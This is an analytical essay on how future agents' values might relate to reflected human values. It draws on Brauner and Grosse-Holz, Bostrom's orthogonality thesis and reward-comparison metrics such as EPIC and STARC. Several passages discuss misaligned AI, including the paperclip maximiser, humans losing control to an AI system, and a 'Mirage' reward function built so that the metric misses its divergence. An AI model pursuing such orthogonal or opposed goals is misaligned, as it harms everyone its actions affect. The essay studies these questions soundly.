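# How future agents' values may relate to reflected human values: parallel, orthogonal or opposed

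## The question and the terms it needs

Whoever holds power over the long-term future will probably shape it to suit their own preferences. This report calls them "future agents", and they might be human descendants, digital minds (minds that run on computers), AI systems or extraterrestrials. If we judge the result by what people today would want after long and careful reflection, how good it is likely to be depends on how the two sets of preferences relate. Future agents may want the same things, things that humans on reflection would neither like nor dislike, or things that humans would hate.

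Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, called these relations parallel, orthogonal and anti-parallel (here, "opposed"). They thought the first two likely and the third fairly unlikely, mainly because the preference space is so vast that an exact reversal of human values would be surprising. The preference space is all the preferences an agent could have, together with some way of saying how likely each is.

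### Where the scheme comes from

The two authors instead asked whether reducing the risk of human extinction is good, as many people who care about the distant future assume. If humanity survives and spreads through space, its descendants might live terrible lives that they cannot escape, or do great harm to other beings, and then survival would not be good. So to answer the question, we first need some estimate of how good a future with humanity in it would be.

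Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that what happens over the coming billions of years matters morally, and that people should aim at what they would want after idealised reflection, which may differ from what they want now. For most of the argument they are also consequentialists, judging actions by the resulting state of the world. For large parts of it they add welfarism, the view that the welfare of sentient beings is what makes a state of the world good or bad, and sum welfare across beings, so that two equally happy beings count for twice as much as one and a new happy life counts as a gain. On these assumptions, nearly all the expected good or bad in humanity's future lies in scenarios where its descendants colonise space, because those scenarios would contain most of the beings.

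They first tried to reach an estimate by extrapolating the present, with its humans, farmed animals and wild animals, to other planets. This gave no stable answer, because the total changed sign when they changed how they weighted the welfare of animals with small brains. They then asked, more abstractly, what tools and preferences future agents would have, and the three relations are part of this second approach. Much of it does not depend on welfarism, since anyone who wants their own reflected preferences satisfied, whatever these turn out to be, has reason to hope that the agents in charge will share them.

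Moral views differ in how much weight they give to preventing bad things compared with creating good ones, and this difference affects every part of the question. A disvalue-focused view holds that prevention matters much more. On a strong version, spreading sentient beings through space can look like a mistake even if the future has a far better ratio of good to bad than the present, because the absolute amount of suffering goes up.

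Brauner wrote in the comments below the article on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had never given the scheme much weight in the case for reducing extinction risk, and that he found the later parts of the argument more robust. He also said that the scheme's conclusion depends critically on whether future agents' preferences will align with ours. Others doubted the article's overall conclusion, including Pilz, Bergman and colleagues, who wrote a reply explaining why reducing extinction risk could have negative expected value.

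### Why preferences matter more as tools improve

A utility function is a compact way to write down a set of preferences. It assigns a number to every possible state of the world, and a higher number means that the agent prefers that state. Write $U_F$ for the utility function of the future agents and $U_R$ for the one that captures our reflected preferences. Let $W$ be the set of worlds that the future agents can bring about with the tools they have. If they choose the world they like best, they pick

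$$w^* = \arg\max_{w \in W} U_F(w),$$

that is, the world in $W$ with the highest score on $U_F$. The question is then how large $U_R(w^*)$ is: how the world that they choose scores by the other function.

Better tools enlarge $W$. A larger set of options cannot lower the best available score on $U_F$, but the option that scores best on $U_F$ may score lower on $U_R$ than the previous one did. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people in the future will aim at what is good, gives an example. Hedonists think a life goes well when it feels good, while preference-satisfaction theorists think it goes well when the person's preferences are fulfilled. Today both want people to be healthy. With far more powerful technology, hedonists may aim for an undifferentiated state of bliss with hardly any meaningful preferences, which preference-satisfaction theorists may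 consider little improvement, or even a change for the worse.

For example, suppose that curing common diseases scores 5 on both functions and that no available option scores higher on either. The future agents cure the diseases. Then a new technology makes two more worlds possible, one that scores 100 on $U_F$ and 3 on $U_R$, and another that scores 3 on $U_F$ and 100 on $U_R$. The future agents choose the first. The world's score on $U_R$ falls from 5 to 3, when it could have risen to 100. Before the new technology, it would have been hard to tell that the two functions differed.

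Tools also enlarge the side-effects of agents' actions, meaning the results that agents neither seek nor try to avoid. The technology behind factory farming does enormous harm to animals, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that people developed it because they wanted to eat meat, not because they wanted to hurt animals. In the notation above, the suffering is a feature of $w^*$ that does not affect $U_F$.

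The formula is a fairly drastic simplification because it treats the future agents as a single chooser who gets what it wants. At present, economic and political systems often produce outcomes that match nobody's preferences very well and that favour people with money and influence. Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede this, but they expect future agents to have better tools for settling disagreements. They add that, to the extent the objection holds, we should expect outcomes with little connection to human values even if the agents' preferences are good.

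### Reflected preferences and other-regarding preferences

Reflected preferences are those that a person or group would have after an idealised process of learning and deliberation. Suppose a cook boils lobsters alive because she believes that they feel nothing. If she would stop on learning that they feel pain, she has a reflected preference against the practice, even though she has no present preference against it. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) described a more ambitious version, in which we could ask a machine far more intelligent than any human to estimate how we would have judged various outcomes if we had thought about them for a very long time, with better memory and more intelligence.

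Each person decides how far the idealisation of their preferences should go. Some might want to become much smarter and spend millions of years in philosophical discussion before trusting the result, while others might want to keep most of their current moral intuitions and correct only their factual errors. Brauner and Grosse-Holz allow for both, and think their main claim holds for most of the processes people would choose. Whether different people would reach the same preferences is disputed, so "our reflected preferences" may not refer to a single set. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that readers who expect their own reflected values to be very unlike everyone else's should therefore find the argument less convincing.

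The comparison is needed because we cannot assume that future people will care about roughly what people care about now. In *Axiological Futurism*, which proposes a systematic study of how values may change, Danaher points out that most societies long held slaves and women to be morally inferior to property-owning men, and that this changed dramatically over the 19th and 20th centuries. He complains that people who study the future often predict great changes in technology but hardly any in values. Some changes in values may come from reflection. Others may be value drift, which is change that no one chose and that does not come from better reasons.

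Preferences can also be self-regarding or other-regarding. A preference is self-regarding if it depends on how the agent expects the preferred state of affairs to affect the agent, and other-regarding if it does not. Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the difference with two parties at war. Members of one side may have a self-regarding wish for members of the other to die, so that they can win and take the enemy's resources. Or they may have an other-regarding wish, having come to hate the enemy so intensely that they would want them to suffer even if they gained nothing from it. If a treaty offered them the resources without further fighting, the first motive for killing would disappear but the second would remain.

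Other-regarding preferences can be kind, cruel or neutral, as when somebody wants a landscape to look a certain way. Self-regarding preferences need not harm others, since people who trade for their own benefit usually benefit their partners too. Satisfying an other-regarding preference can also please the person who holds it. Parents are glad to know that their children are happy, but they would want their children to be happy even if they never found out.

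The three relations are between the other-regarding preferences of future agents and those of humans after reflection. Comparing self-regarding preferences would tell us little, because these can conflict even between people with the same character, as when two people each want the last piece of cake. Other-regarding preferences matter a good deal because the future may contain many beings that have no power over it. Some may be sentient tools, which are beings that can feel and that powerful agents create or keep because they are useful. Animals farmed for meat are a present example, and future ones might include simulated minds made for experiments or entertainment. Sentient tools could greatly outnumber the agents in charge, and their welfare would depend largely on whether those agents care about anyone besides themselves.

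### The three relations

Two supporters of the same team at a football match have parallel preferences about the result, because both want that team to win. Supporters of rival teams have opposed preferences, because each wants the other's team to lose. A birdwatcher who has come to check on the swifts nesting in the stand has preferences orthogonal to the supporters', because she doesn't care who wins and they don't care about swifts.

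Future agents' preferences are parallel to our reflected preferences if the agents value what we would value on reflection. They are orthogonal if the agents value things we would be neutral about on reflection and are indifferent to what we would value. They are opposed if the agents value what we would disvalue on reflection. These are points on a spectrum, and actual agents could easily fall between them. If someone cares only about some good X, and future agents care equally about X, Y and Z, the agents' preferences are between parallel and orthogonal. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note of a similar case that the agents might still produce more X than that person would have, because they know so much more about the world.

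The standard example of orthogonal values is the paperclip maximiser. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A well-meaning team could create one by making a bad mistake in designing its goals, and it would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. This would be a catastrophe for everyone alive, but a paperclip maximiser has no particular aversion to flourishing life, just as humans have no particular aversion to paperclips. People would die because they and their planet are made of useful material, so their deaths would be a means or a side-effect. An agent with opposed values would put resources into making life go badly, and would continue even when it had all the material it could use.

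How two parties' preferences relate does not settle how their actions relate. For example, conservationists want ecosystems to last and have no wish for animals to suffer, while people who campaign against wild animal suffering have nothing against ecosystems as such. The two groups may still give opposite advice about destroying a habitat. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that, unlike truly opposed parties, these groups have room to compromise. If someone finds a way to keep the ecosystem and relieve the suffering, both can have most of what they want. No such arrangement exists when one side wants the animals to suffer and the other wants them not to.

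### Two uses of "orthogonal"

The word "orthogonal" has another, better-known use in writing about AI, and the two are easily confused. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals can be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. He allows for some weak constraints, such as that a very unintelligent system may lack the memory for very complex goals, and that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

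He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a future Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still plan superbly, and that is enough for the thesis.

The orthogonality thesis concerns two properties of one agent, its intelligence and its final goals. Orthogonality of values is a relation between two parties' preferences, whatever their intelligence. The thesis does not entail that an agent's values are orthogonal to ours, nor does the reverse hold. If the thesis is true, there could be a superintelligence that shares our reflected preferences, another that wants only paperclips and a third that is devoted to misery, but the thesis does not imply that any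 of them is more likely. Bostrom says that it concerns what is logically possible, and he goes on to describe ways of predicting an agent's goals, for instance from what its designers intended or from the human brain it was copied from. If the thesis is false because every sufficiently intelligent mind ends up wanting only to prove theorems, those minds' values are still orthogonal to ours, provided that our reflected preferences are neutral about theorems and the theorem-provers are neutral about everything we care about.

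The two are easy to confuse because the same thought experiment illustrates both. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a short reference entry, describes a powerful optimiser that could seek goals completely alien to ours, and adds "orthogonality thesis" in brackets. That is a fair statement of what the thesis permits, but a reader may take "could" to mean "will", and the thesis gives no probability that such an optimiser will have alien goals. It does remove one reason for optimism, the hope that intelligence alone would bring good values. Bostrom grants that there may be moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent who grasped them. He claims only that an agent could be highly intelligent without being rational in that fuller sense. The thesis therefore leaves open the possibility that future agents who care about moral reflection might come to agree with us.

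To judge which relation to expect, we need a measure of agreement between two sets of preferences and a starting probability based on the size of the preference space. We then adjust that probability for where the agents come from and for the ways opposed values or outcomes could arise. Finally, we assess how valuable each relation would be and combine the results into an estimate.

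## How to measure agreement between two sets of preferences

"Parallel", "orthogonal" and "opposed" describe directions. They can also describe preferences because a utility function over a list of outcomes is a list of numbers, one for each outcome. We can treat these numbers as the coordinates of an arrow. With two outcomes, the arrow lies on a flat page. With a thousand, it lies in a thousand-dimensional space, but any two arrows still have an angle between them. We can measure how far two parties agree by measuring this angle, after removing anything in the numbers that doesn't reflect the parties' preferences.

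### From two utility functions to one number

We can multiply a utility function by any positive number and add any constant without changing a single choice, even between gambles. In the same way, we can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32 without changing how hot it is. If I score three outcomes 0, 1 and 2, and you score them 50, 60 and 70, we have identical preferences.

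Comparing the raw numbers can therefore mislead badly. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), a paper on comparing the goals given to AI systems, describes two ways this can happen. If we multiply a function by a million, the result is numerically very far from the original but represents the same preferences. If we shrink a function almost to zero and then flip the sign of the shrunken version, the two versions are numerically very close but represent exactly opposite preferences.

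So we first choose a set of outcomes and give each outcome $i$ a weight $p_i$, with the weights adding up to 1. We then centre each function by subtracting its average $\mu$, and scale it by dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma$, which is a measure of how far its scores typically lie from the average. Finally, we multiply the two parties' scores for each outcome and take the average. This gives the correlation:

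$$\rho = \sum_i p_i \cdot \frac{U_F(i)-\mu_F}{\sigma_F} \cdot \frac{U_R(i)-\mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

As before, $U_F$ is the future agents' utility function and $U_R$ is the one for our reflected preferences. A correlation $\rho$ of 1 between them means they are parallel, 0 means orthogonal and -1 means opposed. With equal weights, $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the two centred arrows.

Intermediate correlations are common. In the earlier example, a person cares only about X, and the future agents care equally about X, Y and Z. If the three goods vary independently and by the same amount, the correlation is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, which corresponds to an angle of about 55 degrees.

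The formula doesn't work for an agent who is indifferent between all the outcomes, because its standard deviation is zero and its arrow has no direction. Skalse and colleagues mention setting the angle to 90 degrees in this case. That seems right here too, since an agent who cares about none of the things we care about is neither for us nor against us.

### Which outcomes to count

The dispute between conservationists and campaigners against wild animal suffering shows how much measured agreement depends on the choice of outcomes. Suppose there are four equally likely outcomes. The conservationist scores an outcome 1 if the habitat remains and 0 if someone clears it. The campaigner scores it 1 if the animals do not suffer and 0 if they do.

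| Outcome | Conservationist | Welfare advocate | Product after centring and scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat kept, animals well | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Habitat kept, animals suffering | 1 | 0 | -1 |
| Habitat cleared, no suffering | 0 | 1 | -1 |
| Habitat cleared, animals suffering | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Both functions have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so every 1 becomes +1 and every 0 becomes -1. The products average 0, so the preferences are orthogonal.

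Now suppose that nobody knows how to help wild animals, and that the only feasible outcomes are a habitat full of suffering animals and a cleared habitat with no suffering. Both remaining products are -1, so the correlation is also -1. The two parties will oppose each other over every hectare, although neither has changed its preferences. Changing the weights also changes the correlation. If all four outcomes are possible, but the two that divide the parties have a probability of 40% each and the other two 10% each, the correlation is -0.6.

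Then someone finds a way to keep the habitat and relieve the suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention a compromise of this kind, the philosopher David Pearce's "hedonistic imperative", which proposes using technology to abolish suffering throughout the living world. Both parties give the new option their top score, so they are no longer in conflict. The correlation over the three outcomes that are now feasible is still -0.5, because it averages over all of them, even though agents who can choose will pick only one.

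A sadist gives a score of 1 to outcomes in which the animals suffer and 0 to the others. Over all four outcomes, these scores have a correlation of -1 with the welfare advocate's, so no new way of treating the animals could please both.

We can calculate the correlation between two parties' preferences over every combination of the things they care about, or over only the combinations that are feasible now. The first shows how their preferences relate, and the second shows whether they will recommend the same actions. When Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that orthogonal preferences can lead to opposed actions, they are combining a correlation of 0 over all combinations with one of -1 over the feasible ones. Because they expect future agents to have much better tools, the correlation over all combinations is more informative about the far future. It also gives more reason for hope in this example,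 but it need not in others.

### Distances between reward functions

Machine learning researchers face a practical version of this problem. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a reward function specifies the reward for each step. Engineers often cannot write a function that captures what they want, so they have the program infer one from people's demonstrations or choices. They then need to know how far the inferred function is from what people wanted.

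The usual way to check an inferred reward function was to train a program on it and watch what the program did. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of how this can fail. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the program has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as the program can reach A, it goes there and looks reliable. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, which the user likes least. If the user's and the program's scores for the states are each evenly spaced, the correlation between them is 0.5 over all three states and -1 over B and C alone.

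Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing the functions directly, with a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Reward functions need one more correction than ordinary utility functions. Engineers sometimes add "shaping", which is extra reward for moving towards a goal, matched by a charge for moving away. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, the shaped reward is

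$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state and $\gamma$ is the factor by which the program discounts the next step. Over a long run the extras cancel out, except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so the best course of action stays the same. EPIC first strips out the shaping by adjusting each reward for the average reward available from the states at either end of the step. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ and turns it into a distance:

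$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for parallel functions, about 0.71 for orthogonal ones and 1 for opposed ones. If both arrows are scaled to length 1, it equals half the straight-line distance between their tips. An orthogonal function is exactly halfway between parallel and opposed in angle, but it is closer to opposed on this scale because the distance is measured in a straight line.

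With a proper distance, the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour. This is useful because nobody can consult our reflected preferences directly. If we had a stand-in that we knew lay within 0.1 of them, we could measure the future agents' distance to the stand-in instead, and the result would be within 0.1 of the true distance. Gleave and colleagues suggest this for cases where the true reward function is hard to consult.

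To compute EPIC, we have to choose how much weight each possible step gets. Gleave and colleagues tested the effect of this choice in a simulated maze, where a program has to steer a point around a wall to a goal. For the functions they had learned from data, changing the weights changed the distances by less than a factor of two and left the functions' ranking the same. But they also designed a function, "Mirage", to make the measure fail. It matched the true reward function everywhere, except that it gave an even larger reward in one remote spot behind the wall. The distance between Mirage and the true function was 0.017 when the weights came from a program that moved at random and seldom found the spot, and practically zero when they came from an expert that headed straight for the goal. It rose to about 0.4 with a mixture of the two, which covered more of the maze. A program trained on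 Mirage scored around -30 on the true function, about as badly as the worst in the experiment, while one trained on the true function scored about -5.

I think Mirage is the more worrying kind of case for the far future, because powerful agents are likely to bring about unfamiliar outcomes. Forethought's hedonists and preference-satisfaction theorists similarly agree about health but disagree about undifferentiated bliss. So counting only familiar outcomes can make two parties look more opposed than they are, as with the habitat, or much more alike.

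Counting too many outcomes also causes problems. EPIC doesn't use information about which actions lead where, so it may give weight to steps that could never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC therefore evaluates learned functions on inputs unlike any in their training, where their values are unreliable. Large values for impossible outcomes can also hide disagreement about feasible ones. Suppose that two functions both assign 1000 and -1000 to two impossible outcomes, while for the two feasible outcomes one function assigns 1 and -1 and the other -1 and 1. The correlation over all four is 0.999998, but the functions are exactly opposed on the two outcomes that could happen.

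Skalse and colleagues designed the STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics to fix this. These metrics depend on what actions can achieve in a given environment, and they treat two functions as the same exactly when both rank all policies, or rules for choosing actions, in the same order there. They measure the angle between the two arrows after projecting both onto the set of achievable results, like comparing the shadows of two sticks on the ground.

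STARC distances give guarantees about regret. Suppose an agent switches from one policy to another because $R_2$ ranks the new one at least as high. The regret is how much worse the new policy is according to $R_1$, as a share of the gap between the best and worst results that $R_1$ allows. Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance is both sufficient and necessary for the worst possible regret to be small. EPIC gives neither guarantee. It limits the loss, but the limit is proportional to the overall size of the reward function, and that size may come mostly from outcomes that cannot happen. EPIC can also assign a positive distance to functions that agree about every policy in every environment.

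The STARC paper then compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation between distance and actual regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable STARC metric. So EPIC was already a decent guide in practice, and STARC improved on it moderately.

Skalse and colleagues also tested the distance on a simulated robot arm, using reward functions they expected to be equivalent, similar, orthogonal and opposite to the true one. This version of the distance should run from 0 for equivalent functions to 2 for opposite ones, with orthogonal ones at about 1.41. The estimates were 0.90, 1.26, 1.38 and 1.71. The ranking was correct, but the estimates were bunched around the orthogonal value. They attribute the high estimate for the equivalent function to noise. Poor data will probably distort estimates of how two parties' values relate in a similar way, because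 noise tends to make related things look unrelated.

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes these distances as particularly suitable when engineers have data containing the true rewards. When we compare future agents' values with reflected human preferences, we don't have even poor data of this kind for the human side. The procedure still carries over, as does the warning that a claim about agreement is incomplete until we say which outcomes it covers.

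### Shares of resources

A correlation compares one utility function with another, but a civilisation may contain many agents who want different things and have different amounts of power. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore also measure the resources that future agents spend on parallel, orthogonal and opposed aims. In one rough calculation, whose inputs they call wild guesses, they assume that future agents will spend 40 times as much on other-regarding preferences parallel to ours as on opposed ones.

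They also note that the ratio is compatible with most resources going to orthogonal aims. For example, future agents might spend 80% of their resources on parallel aims, 2% on opposed aims and 18% on orthogonal ones. Or they might spend 4% on parallel aims, 0.1% on opposed aims and 95.9% on orthogonal ones. The ratio of parallel to opposed spending is 40 in both cases, but agents in the first case spend twenty times as much on both the things we value and the things we would hate.

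We can apply this measure to the present, at least in principle. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest looking at how much money people spend on kind and on cruel other-regarding preferences. Some government budgets clearly serve kind ones. Budgets that clearly serve cruel ones are harder to find, though Brauner and Grosse-Holz think at least part of military spending might. The comparison is difficult because we have to know the motive for the spending. A missile that a country buys to deter an invasion, for example, serves a self-regarding preference and falls outside the comparison.

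The two measures can give quite different impressions. Suppose we care equally about habitats lasting and animals being well. One group of future agents cares equally about habitats lasting and animals suffering. Another group cares only about abstract sculpture. If all these things vary independently and by the same amount, both groups' preferences have a correlation of exactly 0 with ours. For the first group, this is because agreement about habitats cancels out disagreement about animals. If that group splits its resources evenly, it will use half of them to hurt animals, while the second group will use none for that. A correlation of 0 therefore doesn't show that agents are orthogonal in the original sense, which requires them to value things we are neutral about.

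Spending shares are the better measure for estimating how much good or harm to expect, especially from a mixed population. Correlation is better for comparing two specific parties, or for studying how preferences are spread across the whole preference space. When that space has many dimensions, two directions picked at random are nearly always close to orthogonal.

Spending is an imperfect guide to preferences because it also depends on prices and laws. Agents who care equally about X, Y and Z, and always want more of each, may spend everything on whichever is cheapest. If that is Y, they spend nothing on X, even though their preferences have a correlation of 0.58 with those of someone who cares only about X. For similar reasons, even a high correlation can yield little value. Laws against cruelty reduce what people spend on it without necessarily changing what they want. Spending shares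 also leave out side effects, so a budget sorted by aims would not include the suffering on factory farms.

### Values that do not fit a utility function

Everything so far assumes that we can write down what each party wants as a utility function, or at least sort its aims into three groups. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that utility functions at best approximate human preferences, and that preferences are a poor summary of human values.

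Zhi-Xuan and colleagues first object that a utility function makes any two outcomes comparable by giving each a number, whereas human preferences may be incomplete. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary abroad would make her prefer to move, but it may well not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments which found that people do have incomplete preferences.

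Ideal reflection may not close these gaps. The usual argument that it should is that gaps make people exploitable. Someone who cannot rank the two countries might swap the first for the second, and then the second for a slightly poorer version of the first, ending up worse off than she began. But she can keep her gaps and still avoid this loss by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already turned down. On this basis, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that rationality does not require complete preferences. If they are right, then for some pairs of futures there may be no answer to which one we would prefer, even after ideal reflection.

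The other complaint is that a preference ranks one thing above another without including the reasons. People construct their preferences from values such as honesty, beauty and health, and they use these values to judge new things. We may therefore learn very little from someone's past choices about how she would judge options she has never faced, and the far future will consist largely of such options.

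I think both complaints are largely correct, but much of the scheme still works. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that within a particular context people will usually trade their values off against each other, so a local utility function can represent their preferences. We can therefore still compute a correlation over a limited set of outcomes. For a wider set, they suggest representing preferences with a range of utilities or with a separate score for each value. We could then compute the correlation for every way of filling the gaps in those preferences, and report the range of results.

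For example, suppose that on reflection we would care about both habitats and animal welfare, but with no fixed weighting between them. Our utility function is then $wH + (1-w)A$, where $H$ is habitats, $A$ is animal welfare, and $w$ could be anything from 0 to 1. If $H$ and $A$ vary independently and by the same amount, the correlation between our utility function and that of future agents who care equally about both is between 0.71 and 1. The correlation is between 0 and 1 for agents who care only about animals, and between -1 and 0 for agents who want animals to suffer. These ranges are wide, but they still separate agents who might be parallel to us from agents who might be opposed.

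We can also measure agreement without numbers by asking, for each of our values, whether future agents would promote it, ignore it or work against it. In one of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's examples, we might on reflection want a certain class of beings to be free. Future agents might easily not care about those beings, but they seem much less likely to specifically want them to be unfree. To make this comparison, we need to know that we value freedom for these beings, but not how much of it we would trade for beauty.

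A single number cannot always describe how two parties' values relate across the whole future. Gaps in our preferences also complicate the word "neutral", because we may be unable to rank two futures and still care intensely about what is at stake in each, as the woman choosing between countries does. If future agents firmly prefer one of those futures, their values are not orthogonal to ours, because they are deciding something that matters to us and that we have not settled.

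## What the size of the preference space shows

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect future agents who care about moral reflection to end up with values somewhat like ours. They argue that in other cases, such as when humans lose control to an AI system or when human values drift at random, the agents' preferences will in expectation be orthogonal to ours rather than opposed. The space of possible preferences is vast, so preferences that develop differently from ours are much more likely to be completely different than exactly opposite.

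The example of the beings whose freedom we would come to want shows why. Future agents would oppose us only if they had a preference about the same beings, that preference concerned the beings' freedom, and it opposed that freedom. Each condition rules out a large part of the space of possible preferences.

The comparison is lopsided as worded, because only one direction in the space is exactly opposite to ours, while most of the space is completely different. The claim would therefore hold for almost any space with more than a few dimensions. Exact agreement is just as improbable as exact opposition. A more useful question is how likely the agents are to be strongly opposed to us, say with a correlation below -0.5. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give no formal model that would answer this. Except where a source is named, this report adds the models and calculations below to test their argument.

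### Random directions

Suppose there are $n$ yes-or-no issues, and that we and the future agents care equally about all of them. Suppose also that a separate coin toss for each issue decides whether the agents agree with us. The correlation between their preferences and ours is then the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by $n$. With 100 issues, the correlation averages 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A correlation of -0.5 or lower would require the agents to disagree with us on at least 75 issues, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million.

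Real agents care about some issues more than others, so we let their arrow point in any direction and treat all directions as equally likely. If both arrows have length 1 and we choose the axes so that ours lies along the first one, the cosine of the angle between them is the first coordinate of the agents' arrow. Every direction has an equally likely mirror image whose first coordinate has the opposite sign, so the average cosine is 0. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of the $n$ coordinates add up to 1. All the squares have the same average, which must therefore be $1/n$. Since the average cosine is 0, its standard deviation is the square root of this, $1/\sqrt{n}$.

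With three dimensions, we can picture this on a globe. Our arrow points from the centre to the North Pole, and the cosine is below -0.5 if the agents' arrow points south of latitude 30° S. When parallel cuts divide a sphere into slices, each slice's surface area is proportional to its height. The cap south of 30° S spans a quarter of the height from pole to pole, so it has a quarter of the surface, and the chance of strong opposition is 25%.

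In higher dimensions, more and more of the surface lies near the equator, where the cosine is close to 0. The relative likelihood of a cosine $t$ is

$$(1-t^2)^{(n-3)/2}.$$

For $n = 3$ the exponent is 0, and every cosine is equally likely. For $n = 100$, a cosine of -0.5 is less than a millionth as likely as a cosine of 0. Adding up the likelihoods below -0.5 gives these chances:

| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Chance of a cosine below -0.5 |
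|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.22 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.000005% |

If the preference space has 100 dimensions and all directions are equally likely, the chance of strong opposition is about 5 in 100 million, which would make Brauner and Grosse-Holz right by a very wide margin.

But a correlation near 0 may not be what they had in mind. In the coin-toss model, it comes from agreements and disagreements that cancel out, as with the agents who cared about habitats but wanted animals to suffer. If the typical agent can settle each issue as it likes, we will get what we want on about half of the issues and the opposite on the rest.

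The example about freedom fits a model in which each party cares about only a few of the things it could care about. Suppose there are a million such things, and we and the agents each care about 100 of them, picked at random. We should expect to have $100 \times 100 / 1{,}000{,}000 = 0.01$ of them in common. The chance of any overlap is about 1%, and the chance that the agents want the opposite of what we want on anything is about 0.5%. But if each party cares about 10,000 of the million things, they will have about 100 in common and conflict over about 50 of those. The correlation between our values and theirs will still be very close to 0.

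So the agents will be indifferent to what we value only if the space has vastly more dimensions than the number of things each party cares about. Even indifferent agents can do great harm through side effects, which neither model includes.

### Size makes agreement unlikely too

Reversing all of an agent's preferences turns strong opposition to us into strong agreement, and vice versa. So if every direction is equally likely, strong agreement and strong opposition are equally likely, whatever the number of dimensions. With 100 dimensions, the chance that an agent's preferences have a correlation above 0.5 with ours is also about 5 in 100 million.

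People who worry about superintelligent AI often stress this half of the result. As Danaher describes their concern, the space of possible artificial minds is vast, and only a narrow subset would be friendly to human flourishing. Brauner and Grosse-Holz apply the same premise to hostile minds and conclude, more reassuringly, that these are also a narrow subset. The two conclusions are compatible, because an agent picked at random from a vast space would probably be neither friendly nor hostile. The premise doesn't make friendly agents more likely than hostile ones, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz don't claim that it does. They expect a tilt towards agreement because future agents may reflect well, which depends on what sort of agents they are and where they come from.

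A large preference space does make a small, consistent bias more decisive, because the exceptions average out over many issues. Suppose that the agents' origins give them a 60% chance of agreeing with us on each issue, instead of 50%. The chance that they disagree with us on most issues is then 35% if there are three issues, but only about 2% if there are 100.

If each issue instead has only a 40% chance of agreement, agents in the larger space will almost certainly disagree with us on most issues. The calculation assumes the issues are independent. If a single cause can reverse the agents' preferences on all of them at once, having more issues does not make that reversal less likely.

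### How likely each preference is

A four-digit bicycle lock has 10,000 possible combinations. If every owner picked one at random, a thief's first guess would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of working. But if one owner in twenty picks 1234, a thief who tries 1234 has a 1 in 20 chance, even though there are still 10,000 combinations. Similarly, knowing that the space of possible preferences is "vast" isn't enough to work out how likely any of them is.

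For example, suppose that the preference space has 100 dimensions and that the agents' preferences point in a random direction 98% of the time. The other 2% of the time, some error gives them our preferences with the sign reversed. The chance of strong opposition is then about 2%, roughly 400,000 times higher than if the direction were always random, even though the space is the same size.

Treating all directions as equally likely is a choice, and its implications depend on how we list the issues. One person might count animal welfare as a single issue, while another might count each species' welfare separately. The second list makes the space look much bigger, but it gives a better estimate only if agents could form their preferences about each species independently, and most people who want cows to be well probably want pigs to be well too.

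Discussions of AI often involve a related space of whole minds, not just their preferences. The reference entry *mind design space* defines it as the configuration space of possible minds. According to the entry, we can safely assume a lot about a human we have never met, such as that they have standard emotions and senses and speak a language. Humans share these traits because of the pressures under which their ancestors evolved. A mind with a different origin need not have any of them.

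Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, has used the size of this space to warn against generalising about minds. Even if we count only minds that a trillion bits or fewer can specify, there are about $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ of them. Any claim that all minds do something has that many chances to be false, and any claim that at least one mind does something has that many chances to be true. By this reasoning, the space probably contains a mind that wants exactly what we would want on reflection and another that wants the exact reverse. But minds are either built or evolve, and neither process draws from the whole space at random.

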